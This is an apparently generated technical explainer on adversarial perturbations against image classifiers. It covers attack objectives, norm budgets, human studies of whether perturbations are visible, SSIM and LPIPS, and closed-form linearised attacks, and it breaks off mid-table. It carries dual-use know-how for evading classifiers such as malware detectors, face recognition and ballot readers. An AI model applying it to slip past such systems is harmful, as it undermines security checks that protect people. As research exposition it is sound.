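# Imperceptible adversarial perturbations and linearised attack objectives

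## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what problem does the attacker solve?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone makes to a machine-learning model's input to make the model's output wrong. The standard case is image classification. An attacker adds a faint, carefully computed pattern to a photograph that a neural network labels correctly. The network then gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence, while a person notices nothing wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers have the same weakness, though what counts as a small change depends on the kind of data.

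Computing an adversarial perturbation is an optimisation problem. Nobody can solve the exact problem, so attackers solve an easier one.

### Scores, gradients and norms

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and computes one score per class. Its label is the class with the highest score. Suppose a network gives a photograph the scores 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for fox and 0.1 for dog. The *classification margin* is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, here 0.3. Once the margin falls below zero, the label has changed. With δ for the perturbation, c for the original class and f for the scores, the margin after the attack is

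$$J(\delta) = f_c(x+\delta) - \max_{l \neq c} f_l(x+\delta).$$

Attackers also work with the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. It is usually the negative logarithm of the correct class's score, which for the cat is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Raising the loss lowers the margin in most cases, but not always. For example, scores of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 give a loss of 0.80 and keep the label "cat", while scores of 0.47, 0.53 and 0 give a lower loss of 0.76 but change the label to "fox". The *attack objective* J is the quantity the attacker minimises, either the margin or the negative of the loss.

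The *gradient* g gives, for every pixel, how fast J changes as that pixel changes, starting from the unaltered image (δ = 0). Training uses the same kind of derivative with respect to the network's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. Suppose an image has three pixels with values between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.30 and g = (−8, 2, −7). The perturbation δ = (0.02, −0.01, 0.02) then changes the margin by about gᵀδ = −0.16 − 0.02 − 0.14 = −0.32, to about −0.02. These figures are approximate because the gradient describes J exactly only for vanishingly small changes.

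Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.02 in this example. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.03. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.05. The attacker's choice of norm hardly matters on three pixels, but it matters a lot on an image of 28 × 28 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.02 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.56, and so does changing one pixel by 0.56, but the single-pixel change is 28 times larger in ℓ∞ and 28 times smaller in ℓ1.

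The number of pixels also explains how such slight changes can matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue this for a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the score rises by εmn. The largest change to any single input stays at ε, while the effect on the score grows with n. With weights of average magnitude 0.1 and changes of 0.01, changing three pixels raises the score by 0.003, and changing 784 pixels raises it by 0.78.

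### How researchers found it

Research on adversarial perturbations began before they became well known in deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email would get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable.

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona et al., 2017; first published in 2013) gave a general method that treats evasion as a minimisation problem. The attacker uses gradient descent to lower the classifier's score for "malicious" while staying within a set distance of the original sample. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the method made a linear classifier misclassify a 3 as a 7, with the total change capped at 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels. A more serious test used malicious PDF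 files and detectors that counted keywords. Adding as few as five to ten keywords almost always got a file past a linear detector. The method could only add content, because removing it tends to break a PDF, and the test did not consider whether a person could see the changes.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" and the condition that people be unable to see the change. They altered photographs until AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every displayed example an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit pixel. A comparison with random noise shows that the direction of the change causes the errors, so an attacker has to compute that direction. For one small network trained on handwritten digits, perturbations with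 an average distortion of 0.065 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images.

### The exact problem and its two substitutes

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, write down what the attacker wants in a form that includes the human observer. Next to the model they place a second classifier, the *oracle*, whose labels are by definition the right ones. For images the oracle represents the naked eye. It has scores and a margin of its own, and the problem is to find a δ such that

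$$J(\delta) < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{oracle}}(\delta) > 0,$$

where J is the model's margin and both margins refer to the same original class. The model must change its label and the eye must keep it. (This takes for granted that the two agreed on the unaltered image.)

Balda and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles to solving this problem. The first is that nobody has the oracle's scores. A person can label an image, but there is no formula for that person's judgement, so a search has nothing to differentiate. Some other tasks do have a usable oracle. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016), from which Balda and colleagues take the idea of an oracle, mentions a virtual machine that runs a suspect PDF to find out whether it is malicious.

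The other obstacle is that the model's own margin may be non-convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point. A network's margin can have many separate valleys, and plateaus with no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues attacked neural networks, their descent halted after a few steps for most of the malicious files because the score was almost flat far from the decision boundary. They had to add a term that pulled the files towards legitimate ones to get the search moving. This difficulty remains even if the oracle is replaced with something simple. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that computing a model's robustness exactly is NP-hard in general even when the only constraint is a bound on an ℓp norm, so no known method does it efficiently in every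 case.

Attackers therefore make two substitutions. In place of the oracle's margin they put a bound on the size of the perturbation, the budget ε. In place of the model's margin they put its first-order Taylor approximation, the straight-line function J(0) + gᵀδ. What remains is to find a δ with

$$J(0) + g^{\top}\delta < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

This problem is convex, and a computer can solve it quickly. Both substitutions rely on ε being small. A small ε makes it plausible that people will not notice the change, and it keeps the linear approximation close to the true margin, since for a smooth function the error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. But the approximation need not become inaccurate at the same perturbation size at which people begin to notice the change.

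### Three senses of "imperceptible"

The oracle condition requires only that people still give the altered image the same label, which is weaker than requiring the change to be imperceptible. A cat with a bright green sticker on its forehead is still a cat, so the image meets the condition. In the earlier paper *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) motivate the condition by remarking that adversarial images look almost unchanged to the naked eye. An image that looks unchanged will keep its label, but the condition also allows images that look very different. Wang and colleagues had already added a second requirement, that an adversarial example be close to the original in the oracle's distance, which is measured on the features a person uses to tell the classes apart. Balda and colleagues kept the label condition but dropped the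 distance requirement.

At least three different requirements hide behind the one word, and Gilmer and colleagues separate them by what an attacker would need in practice.

The weakest requirement is that *the perturbation preserves the label, or more broadly the content*. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers can see that he has cropped the picture, but they don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.

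Another is that *the input raises no suspicion when someone sees it alone*. Suppose someone banned from a building wants to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard. The guard has no original to compare with, so any disguise will do if it looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. This requirement is separate from keeping the label, since the disguise may make the person look like somebody else, and the cropped boxing match keeps its label but would look odd to anyone unaware of the scheme.

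The strictest requirement is that *nobody can tell the altered input from the original*, even side by side. Most people probably take "imperceptible" to mean this, and this report uses the unqualified word in the same way. It is also the requirement for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing real-world attack. Being harder to spot often helps an attacker, but it wasn't essential in any of the cases they considered.

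The norm bound does not match any of the three exactly. When ε is small enough, the bound guarantees indistinguishability, which is much stricter than the oracle condition, and it excludes the sticker, the cropping and every other large change that preserves the label. The original problem may therefore still have many solutions when an attacker finds none within the bound. With a larger ε, the change can be visible, and the bound is meant only to preserve the label. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate both cases in one paper. For photographs, they set ε to the smallest step of an 8-bit image and argue that a classifier should not react to differences that the file format would discard. For handwritten digits, they let every pixel change by a quarter of its range, which is enough to see, and defend this on the grounds that people can still read the digits easily. Gilmer and colleagues go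 further and call the ℓp norm a poor proxy for what people see, a claim that has to be tested with human observers.

### Best attack within a budget, or smallest attack that works

Even the simplified problem may have no solution. In the three-pixel example the margin is 0.30. If no pixel may change by more than 0.01, the straight-line approximation can fall by at most 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.07 = 0.17, and the predicted margin stays positive whatever the attacker does. Balda and colleagues get round this by keeping one of the two conditions and turning the other into the thing to minimise. That gives the two standard forms of the problem:

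$$\min_{\delta}\; J(\delta) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; J(\delta) \le 0.$$

The problem on the left is to find the best attack within a budget, while the one on the right is to find the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Both problems have explicit solutions when the linear function replaces J.

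In the three-pixel example, the best attack within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 leaves a predicted margin of 0.13 and fails, while a budget of 0.02 lowers the margin to −0.04. The smallest successful perturbation moves every pixel by 0.30/17, or just under 0.018, and lands exactly on the decision boundary, where two classes tie. An attack with a fixed budget limits the size of the perturbation but may not change the label. A smallest-perturbation attack changes the label, as far as the approximation holds, but the perturbation may be visible.

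The two discovery papers pose the attacker's problem differently. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label (a *targeted* attack; the margin defined above is *untargeted*, since any wrong label will do). They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss, and searched for a weight that worked. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, describes the smallest ℓ2 attack geometrically, as a projection of the input onto the decision boundary followed by a tiny step across it. Biggio and colleagues preferred a budget because a sample that has barely crossed the boundary is easy to catch by shifting the detection threshold a little. A sensible attacker therefore uses the whole budget to get as far across as possible.

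### What the attacker knows

Both forms need g, and computing g requires access to the model's weights. Researchers usually assume a *white-box* attacker, who knows the model completely. A *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's answers. Few outsiders have white-box access to a commercial system, but Biggio and Roli defend the assumption as a worst case that shows how badly a model can fail when nothing about it is secret.

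Attackers with less knowledge of the target can often compute the attack on a substitute model instead. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on 100 samples labelled by the target, and attacks computed on it were only slightly less likely to evade the real detector than attacks computed with full knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues had more mixed results with handwritten digits. Perturbations computed for one network caused errors on only 5.9% of images in a second network of the same design trained on different data. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly half, the error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

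Even with full knowledge of the model, an attack that follows gradients may miss the most damaging perturbation, and the model then appears more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later, better attacks showed to be weaker than originally reported.

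## Does a small perturbation go unnoticed?

A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to about 3% of its range. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, describe it as the established imperceptible setting for CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. Experiments can test whether people overlook a change of this size, but the result depends a good deal on how the experimenter asks the question.

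### How to measure visibility

In a *yes/no* test, people see one image at a time and say whether someone has altered it. The share of altered images they flag is the detection rate, which means little by itself. A person who flags 80% of the altered images and also 80% of the clean ones cannot see the perturbation at all. A person who flags 40% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones sees it fairly well and is merely reluctant to say so. Signal detection theory, the standard framework in psychology for such tests, combines the two rates into a single number,

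$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate on clean images, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The indiscriminate flagger has d′ = 0. The reluctant one has d′ = −0.25 + 2.05 = 1.80.

In a *paired comparison*, people see the original and the altered version side by side and pick the altered one. Guessing gives 50%, and because people have to pick one, reluctance to report a change no longer affects the result. The same theory predicts that they will be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is about 90% for d′ = 1.80. The reported figure for the same person could therefore be 40% or 90%, depending on the test.

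The two tests also fit different senses of "imperceptible". A paired comparison checks whether images are strictly indistinguishable, while a yes/no test puts people in the position of the guard at the face-recognition camera.

### What people detected

The largest of the recent studies is Redgrave and Czajka (2025), *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online and gave each a yes/no test on 50 images of birds, 224 × 224 pixels in size. The images came from ten photographs, each shown clean and perturbed at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Before the test, participants saw one clean image next to an image perturbed at 8/255, and another next to an image perturbed at 1/255, to show them that the task could be hard. Participants almost always missed the perturbation at 1/255. They flagged most of the altered images at 4/255 and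 over 80% at 8/255.

Four fifths of the images were altered, so someone who always answered "perturbed" would have been right 80% of the time. Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate but don't give a number for it. However, participants rarely flagged images perturbed at 1/255, and there is little reason to think they flagged clean images much more often. The high rate of flagging at 8/255 therefore probably reflects real detection.

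In the same paper, a standard ResNet-50 classifier correctly identified 73.7% of the clean bird photographs but only 0.15% of those perturbed at 1/255, so an attacker has no need for a visible perturbation. A network trained on perturbed images (adversarial training) identified only 34.6% of the clean photographs, but it still got 27.8% right at 1/255 and 4.6% at 8/255. Against that network, an attacker gains a lot by increasing the perturbation to a size that people notice.

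*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people notice perturbations that prevent an image generator trained on someone's photographs from learning their face. Twenty-six volunteers each judged 30 pairs of high-resolution portraits at each of three perturbation budgets. They picked out the altered image in 35% of pairs at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

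Xu and colleagues treat the 35% as chance performance because volunteers had three possible answers (the first image, the second image, or "both images are the same"). But every pair contained an altered image, so "the same" was always wrong. Volunteers who saw no difference and said so would have scored 0%, while those who avoided that answer and guessed would have scored 50%. A score of 35% fits people who saw nothing and spread their guesses over all three answers, but it fits equally well people who spotted the change in 35% of the pairs and answered "the same" for the rest. Counting "the same" answers separately from choices of the wrong image would help to tell these cases apart, and including pairs of identical clean images would have given a false-alarm rate. The study also reports Z-scores of −0.39, 0.28 and 1.23 as complementary evidence, but they add little because they are close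 to the three accuracies converted into standard deviations.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which a yes/no test needs. Participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered. At 16/255, they flagged 42% of the altered images and 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27.4% and 6.9%. Zhao and colleagues stress that participants missed 58% of the altered images at 16/255 even though they were looking for perturbations.

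The participants were also very cautious, with a false-alarm rate near 2%. Their answers give a d′ of about 1.85 at 16/255 and 0.88 at 8/255. By the formula above, people with this sensitivity would pick the altered image out of a pair about 90% of the time at 16/255 and 73% at 8/255. Xu's volunteers managed 88.3% and 60.8%, and their "same" answers will have lowered those scores. The two studies may therefore have measured similar sensitivity, despite headline figures of 42% and 88%. The conversion is rough because it assumes normally distributed impressions and the studies used different images and attacks. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, and changing it by its reported spread of 1.6 points in either direction puts d′ at 16/255 anywhere from 1.6 to 2.45.

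Kamal and colleagues used a different method and set a higher limit. They study an attacker who tampers with the printing of ballots so that a machine misreads whether a voter has filled in a bubble. Their images are greyscale and measure 40 × 50 pixels. Six US election-security experts looked at printed examples at several perturbation budgets and chose by majority vote the levels they considered imperceivable. For a perturbation spread over the whole image, they chose 16/255. Xu's volunteers found the altered portrait nearly nine times out of ten at that level. The vote gives no false-alarm rate, so it cannot show whether the experts could have told altered ballots from clean ones.

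### Why the figures differ

Detection rates at 8/255 were more than 80% in one yes/no test and 27% in another, a large gap even after allowing for caution. Part of it probably comes from the type of perturbation. In a separate study, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attack methods, all with a budget of 16/255. They told the participants that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. The participants picked 84% of the images made with a method called AnyAttack, 54% of those made with SSA-CWA, and about 30% for each of the other two methods. Because participants had to pick 20 images, these percentages rank the methods and are not detection rates, but they differ widely for perturbations that share one ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms don't explain the difference between AnyAttack and SSA-CWA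 either, since SSA-CWA made slightly larger changes in both norms in the paper's main experiments.

How visible a perturbation is also depends on the image. *VIP* (2025), a paper on hiding parts of photographs from models that read images, compared perturbations made with no fixed budget against perturbations held to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, or 51/255. The unrestricted ones gave better image quality. The paper's explanation is that visibility depends on texture, so a single budget for the whole image puts too much noise into flat regions, where it shows most. A perturbation would be easier to see in a photograph of a bird against a clear sky than in one of a bird in dense foliage.

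Instructions change what people look for. Redgrave and Czajka first showed their participants examples of the noise. The participants also saw the same bird in five versions, so a noisy version could stand out against a cleaner one seen earlier. Most people outside a laboratory get no warning, so all these tests probably overstate how often someone would notice a perturbation in daily life.

Image size and viewing time also affect whether people notice a perturbation. Enlarging a 224-pixel photograph turns each altered pixel into a block large enough to see, while the same noise in a high-resolution portrait may be too fine to see at normal size. Xu and colleagues note that above 8/255 their perturbations become more pronounced when the viewer zooms in. Someone with time to zoom in is more likely to notice a perturbation than a voter who glances at a ballot.

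Kamal and colleagues compared the perturbation they had computed with the one they recovered after printing and scanning. For the ℓ∞ attack, the two differed by a root-mean-square amount of 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. Printing and scanning had changed the pattern by about as much as the attacker was allowed to add (16/255, or 0.063). Added noise is harder to notice on a print that is already noisy, so the result for ballots is weak evidence about photographs on a screen.

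### LPIPS and SSIM

Human studies are slow and costly, so many papers compute a similarity score in their place. The two most common are SSIM and LPIPS.

SSIM (structural similarity index) slides a small window over both images and compares brightness, contrast and structure at each position. With μ for the mean of the pixels in the window, σ² for their variance, and σₓₓ′ for the covariance between the original x and the altered image x′, the score is

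$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2)},$$

averaged over all positions. C₁ and C₂ are small constants (usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1) that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Unlike a norm, SSIM takes account of texture. Noise of ±8/255 that is unrelated to the picture lowers the score of a perfectly flat patch to 0.48. On a patch whose own pixels vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise leaves the score at 0.99.

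LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's activations at several layers. It adds up the squared differences, with weights that its designers fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean less similarity.

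Two papers give values for both measures at common budgets. *RAID* (2025) contains 24,000 perturbed images at each budget for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared their perturbations with two harmless operations, high-quality JPEG compression and a two-pixel crop followed by resizing. Xu and colleagues also report an SSIM value at 4/255.

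| Change to the image | Source | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, 4/255 | Xu and colleagues | not given | 0.986 |
| Perturbation, 8/255 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Perturbation, 8/255 | *RAID* | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Perturbation, 16/255 | *RAID* | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Perturbation, 32/255 | *RAID* | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| JPEG compression, quality 95 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.006 | 0.967 |
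| Two-pixel crop and resize | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.074 | 0.696 |

It is reassuring that the scores get steadily worse as the budget grows, but a low distance does not prove that people cannot see the change. Neither scale has a threshold at which changes become visible, and nobody derived one from the human studies above. *RAID* presents its LPIPS and SSIM values only as evidence of lower measured distortion and does not call its perturbations imperceptible. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call their perturbations small but do not claim they are invisible, and they concede that close inspection reveals them in a minority of images. Their LPIPS averages 0.067 but reaches 0.385 on individual images.

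The two measures can also disagree with each other or with human judgement. The two-pixel crop does much more damage than the perturbation at 8/255 when measured by SSIM, although few people would mind a crop that small, and about the same damage when measured by LPIPS. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports the opposite error, with JPEG compression leaving significant artefacts but still receiving low LPIPS values. The same paper compares two versions of an attack at equal strength. SSIM is about 0.96 for both, but LPIPS is 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other. The paper describes the version at 0.24 as reasonably imperceptible, yet 0.24 is also the average LPIPS in *RAID* at 16/255, where SSIM is 0.63 and *RAID* describes clearly measurable structural changes. Reporting only the more flattering score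 can make a perturbation look much subtler than it is.

### The norm fails in both directions

Norms have a more basic problem than either of these measures, because they ignore how the changes are arranged. Brightening every pixel of a flat grey patch by 8/255 gives a perturbation with the same ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms as alternately brightening and darkening the pixels by 8/255 in a chequerboard pattern. SSIM with the original is 0.998 for the evenly brightened patch and 0.48 for the chequerboard. Most people would need the original beside the evenly brightened patch to notice any change.

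No single ℓ∞ budget matches the election experts' judgements. They accepted changes of 16/255 when the perturbation could cover the whole image, 64/255 when it could touch at most 20 pixels, and any size when it could touch only one pixel.

Conversely, a change that nobody notices can have a large norm. If a 224 × 224 greyscale image is black on the left and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel flips 224 pixels along the border from one extreme to the other. This change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 15. Noise of 8/255 on every pixel is smaller by both measures, with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 7, but a viewer is more likely to see it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, use slight shifts and rotations to argue that a small norm is not necessary for two images to look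 alike.

They argue that it is not sufficient either. In online studies with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, they found perturbed images that people often took for a different digit or object, even though the perturbations were within budgets from earlier research. Such a perturbation is worse than one that is merely visible, because it breaks the oracle condition.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned this failure into an attack in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Working with handwritten digits and ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.4, they looked for small perturbations that change the digit people read while a robust network keeps its original answer, which is now wrong. Some of the networks they fooled came with a correct mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget could change their output, but the output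 should have changed when the digit did. Budgets of this size cause trouble because they are close to 0.5, where an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square.

### Perturbations that sway people

Two experiments suggest that perturbations computed for machines also influence people's judgement without their noticing.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people photographs for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a patterned mask to cut off further visual processing. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had computed the perturbations on a group of networks to push each image towards one of the classes. The perturbations had a budget of 32/255, which is large enough for people to notice if they have time to look. Participants chose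 the attacker's intended class more often than when the same perturbation was flipped upside down. Flipping leaves every norm unchanged, so the added noise alone cannot explain the difference.

Small perturbations can influence people's choices even when they are not rushed. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two perturbed versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph contained no cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" slightly but reliably more often than chance, even at budgets as small as 2/255. Redgrave and Czajka's participants performed poorly at that budget when they had to say whether an image was perturbed. The results are compatible because a forced choice can detect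 a faint influence that people would never report seeing.

The effect on people is far weaker than the effect on networks, and no participant in the 2023 experiment mistook a vase for a cat. But the experiment suggests that a perturbation can shift human judgement even when it is too faint for people to report.

### What a norm bound is still good for

Researchers keep using norms because a norm bound is a well-defined test of robustness, even where it models human vision poorly. Two laboratories that use an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 search the same set of perturbations, so they can compare results, and a mathematician can try to prove that no perturbation in the set changes the label. Neither is possible with the set of perturbations that people fail to notice, because that set varies with the screen, the instructions and the viewer.

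The test also does not need the perturbation to be invisible. A bird photograph with faint noise still shows the same bird, so a network that classifies it as something else is wrong, whether or not a person can see the noise. *RAID* takes this position explicitly, describing its larger budgets as bounded, worst-case perturbations. It treats failure on its images as showing that a detector lacks robustness, but acknowledges that another attack may still succeed against a detector that passes. Any norm bound has a similar limit, since a network that withstands all perturbations within 8/255 may still fail when someone shifts the picture by a pixel.

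This defence works only if the true label stays the same throughout the allowed set. That is usually a safe assumption for photographs at 8/255, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that it is false for handwritten digits at 0.4, where a perfect score on the test would be a defect. The defence also doesn't cover claims about stealth. If the attacker has to get past a voter or a moderator, the paper should include a test of whether people notice the perturbation, with clean images mixed in.

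Researchers can also drop the uniform budget and adapt the perturbation to human vision, for instance by moving it into textured regions. These methods need human tests too.

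## How does a linear approximation give the perturbation in closed form?

In the straight-line approximation J(0) + gᵀδ, the first term doesn't depend on δ. Finding the best attack within a budget therefore comes down to

$$\min_{\delta}\; g^{\top}\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

No search is necessary. A single inequality shows how low gᵀδ can go, and the condition for equality gives the perturbation that gets there.

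### Deriving the formula

Hölder's inequality states that for any two vectors

$$|g^{\top}\delta| \le \|g\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p \quad\text{whenever}\quad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Hölder's inequality pairs ℓ∞ with ℓ1, and ℓ2 with itself (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). In the ℓ∞ case, each product gᵢδᵢ is at most |gᵢ| times the largest absolute change, ‖δ‖∞, so the sum of the products is at most ‖g‖₁‖δ‖∞.

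If δ has norm at most ε, then gᵀδ is at least −ε‖g‖q. Here ‖g‖q is the *dual norm* of the gradient, the largest value gᵀδ can take when δ has norm at most 1.

To reach this limit, the attacker has to spend the whole budget and give every δᵢ the opposite sign to gᵢ, so that no two terms cancel. The sizes also have to match, with |δᵢ|ᵖ proportional to |gᵢ|^q. Since q/p = q − 1, this means that |δᵢ| is proportional to |gᵢ|^(q−1). A vector with entries |gᵢ|^(q−1) has an ℓp norm of ‖g‖q^(q−1), so dividing by that number and multiplying by ε gives the right length:

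$$\delta^{*} = -\varepsilon\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)\odot|g|^{\,q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}},$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Substituting this back gives gᵀδ* = −ε‖g‖q^q / ‖g‖q^(q−1) = −ε‖g‖q, which is the lowest possible value. Balda and colleagues prove the general formula this way, and Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, works through the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ cases separately.

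| Budget | Best perturbation | Drop in the linearised objective |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −ε sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ |
| ℓ2 | −ε g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ1 | −ε sign(gₖ) on the coordinate k with the steepest gradient, zero elsewhere | ε‖g‖∞ |

The ℓ1 row is the limit as p approaches 1, where q grows without bound and (|gᵢ|/|gₖ|)^(q−1) therefore shrinks to zero for every coordinate less steep than k. If several coordinates tie for the steepest, the attacker can split the budget among them in any way.

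### Why each norm produces its own pattern

An ℓ∞ constraint lets each pixel change by up to ε, independently of the others. To maximise the linearised objective, the attacker therefore changes every pixel by the full ε, even where the gradient is tiny, and needs only the gradient's sign to choose the direction.

Under an ℓ1 budget, all pixels draw on one shared allowance, and a unit of change costs the same wherever the attacker spends it. The best use of each unit is always the pixel with the steepest gradient, so that pixel gets everything. (This ignores the fact that a real pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1.)

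An ℓ2 budget is also shared between pixels, but the amount a change uses grows with the square of the change. The first small change to a pixel uses almost none of the budget, and each further change of the same size uses more. The best perturbation therefore spreads the budget so that a little more of it would give the same reduction at every pixel, which happens when each pixel's change is proportional to its gradient.

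Other norms fall in between. With p = 4, for example, the exponent q − 1 is 1/3, so a pixel whose gradient is eight times as large changes only twice as much.

Geometrically, a linear function keeps falling in one fixed direction, so its lowest point in the allowed set is on the boundary. For ℓ∞ the set is a cube, and the lowest point is generally a corner, where every coordinate is at its limit. For ℓ1 the set is a diamond, and the lowest point is again generally a corner, where only one coordinate is non-zero. For ℓ2 the set is a ball, and the lowest point is in the direction opposite the gradient.

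### The smallest perturbation that works

The derivation also solves the other form of the problem, where the attacker looks for the smallest δ that brings the linearised margin down to zero. That requires gᵀδ ≤ −J(0), and Hölder's inequality then gives

$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{J(0)}{\|g\|_q}.$$

The best perturbation within a budget reaches this bound when ε equals the right-hand side. Putting that value into the general formula gives

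$$\delta_{\min} = -J(0)\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g)\odot|g|^{\,q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q}}.$$

For ℓ2, the perturbation projects the input onto a flat decision boundary. Chan points out that the usual method of setting derivatives to zero doesn't work for ℓ∞, because that norm isn't differentiable. Finding a lower bound and then a vector that attains it avoids this problem.

The denominator in this formula should be ‖g‖q to the power q. In equation (9) of *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda and colleagues print the power as q − 1, as in the fixed-budget solution. Substituting their version gives a linearised margin of J(0)(1 − ‖g‖q), which is zero only if the gradient's dual norm is exactly 1. The printed perturbation always has size J(0), however steep the objective is, so it is too large when the dual norm is above 1 and too small when it is below 1. The mistake affects only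 this formula, and their bound on the smallest size is correct.

That bound also shows when the linearised problem has no solution. If ε‖g‖q < J(0), even the best perturbation within the budget leaves the linearised margin positive. If the two sides are equal, the attacker can reach the boundary but not cross it, so the margin is still not strictly negative, as the problem requires it to be. Both conclusions apply to the linear approximation, and the network itself may still change its label within the budget if its margin falls faster than the approximation predicts.

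Balda and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by averaging J(0)/‖g‖q over a test set. This measure needs only one gradient per image and, unlike the margin or the gradient alone, it sensibly stays the same when all of a network's scores are multiplied by ten. But the ratio only estimates the distance to the boundary, and the real boundary may be closer.

### An example with three coordinates

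Suppose J(0) = 0.5 and g = (3, −1, 0.5). The three norms of the gradient are

$$\|g\|_1 = 4.5,\qquad \|g\|_2 = \sqrt{10.25}\approx 3.20,\qquad \|g\|_\infty = 3.$$

Dividing 0.5 by each of these gives the smallest budgets that reach the boundary: 0.111 for ℓ∞, 0.156 for ℓ2 and 0.167 for ℓ1. The table shows the three perturbations and their sizes in each norm.

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
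|---|---|---|---|---|
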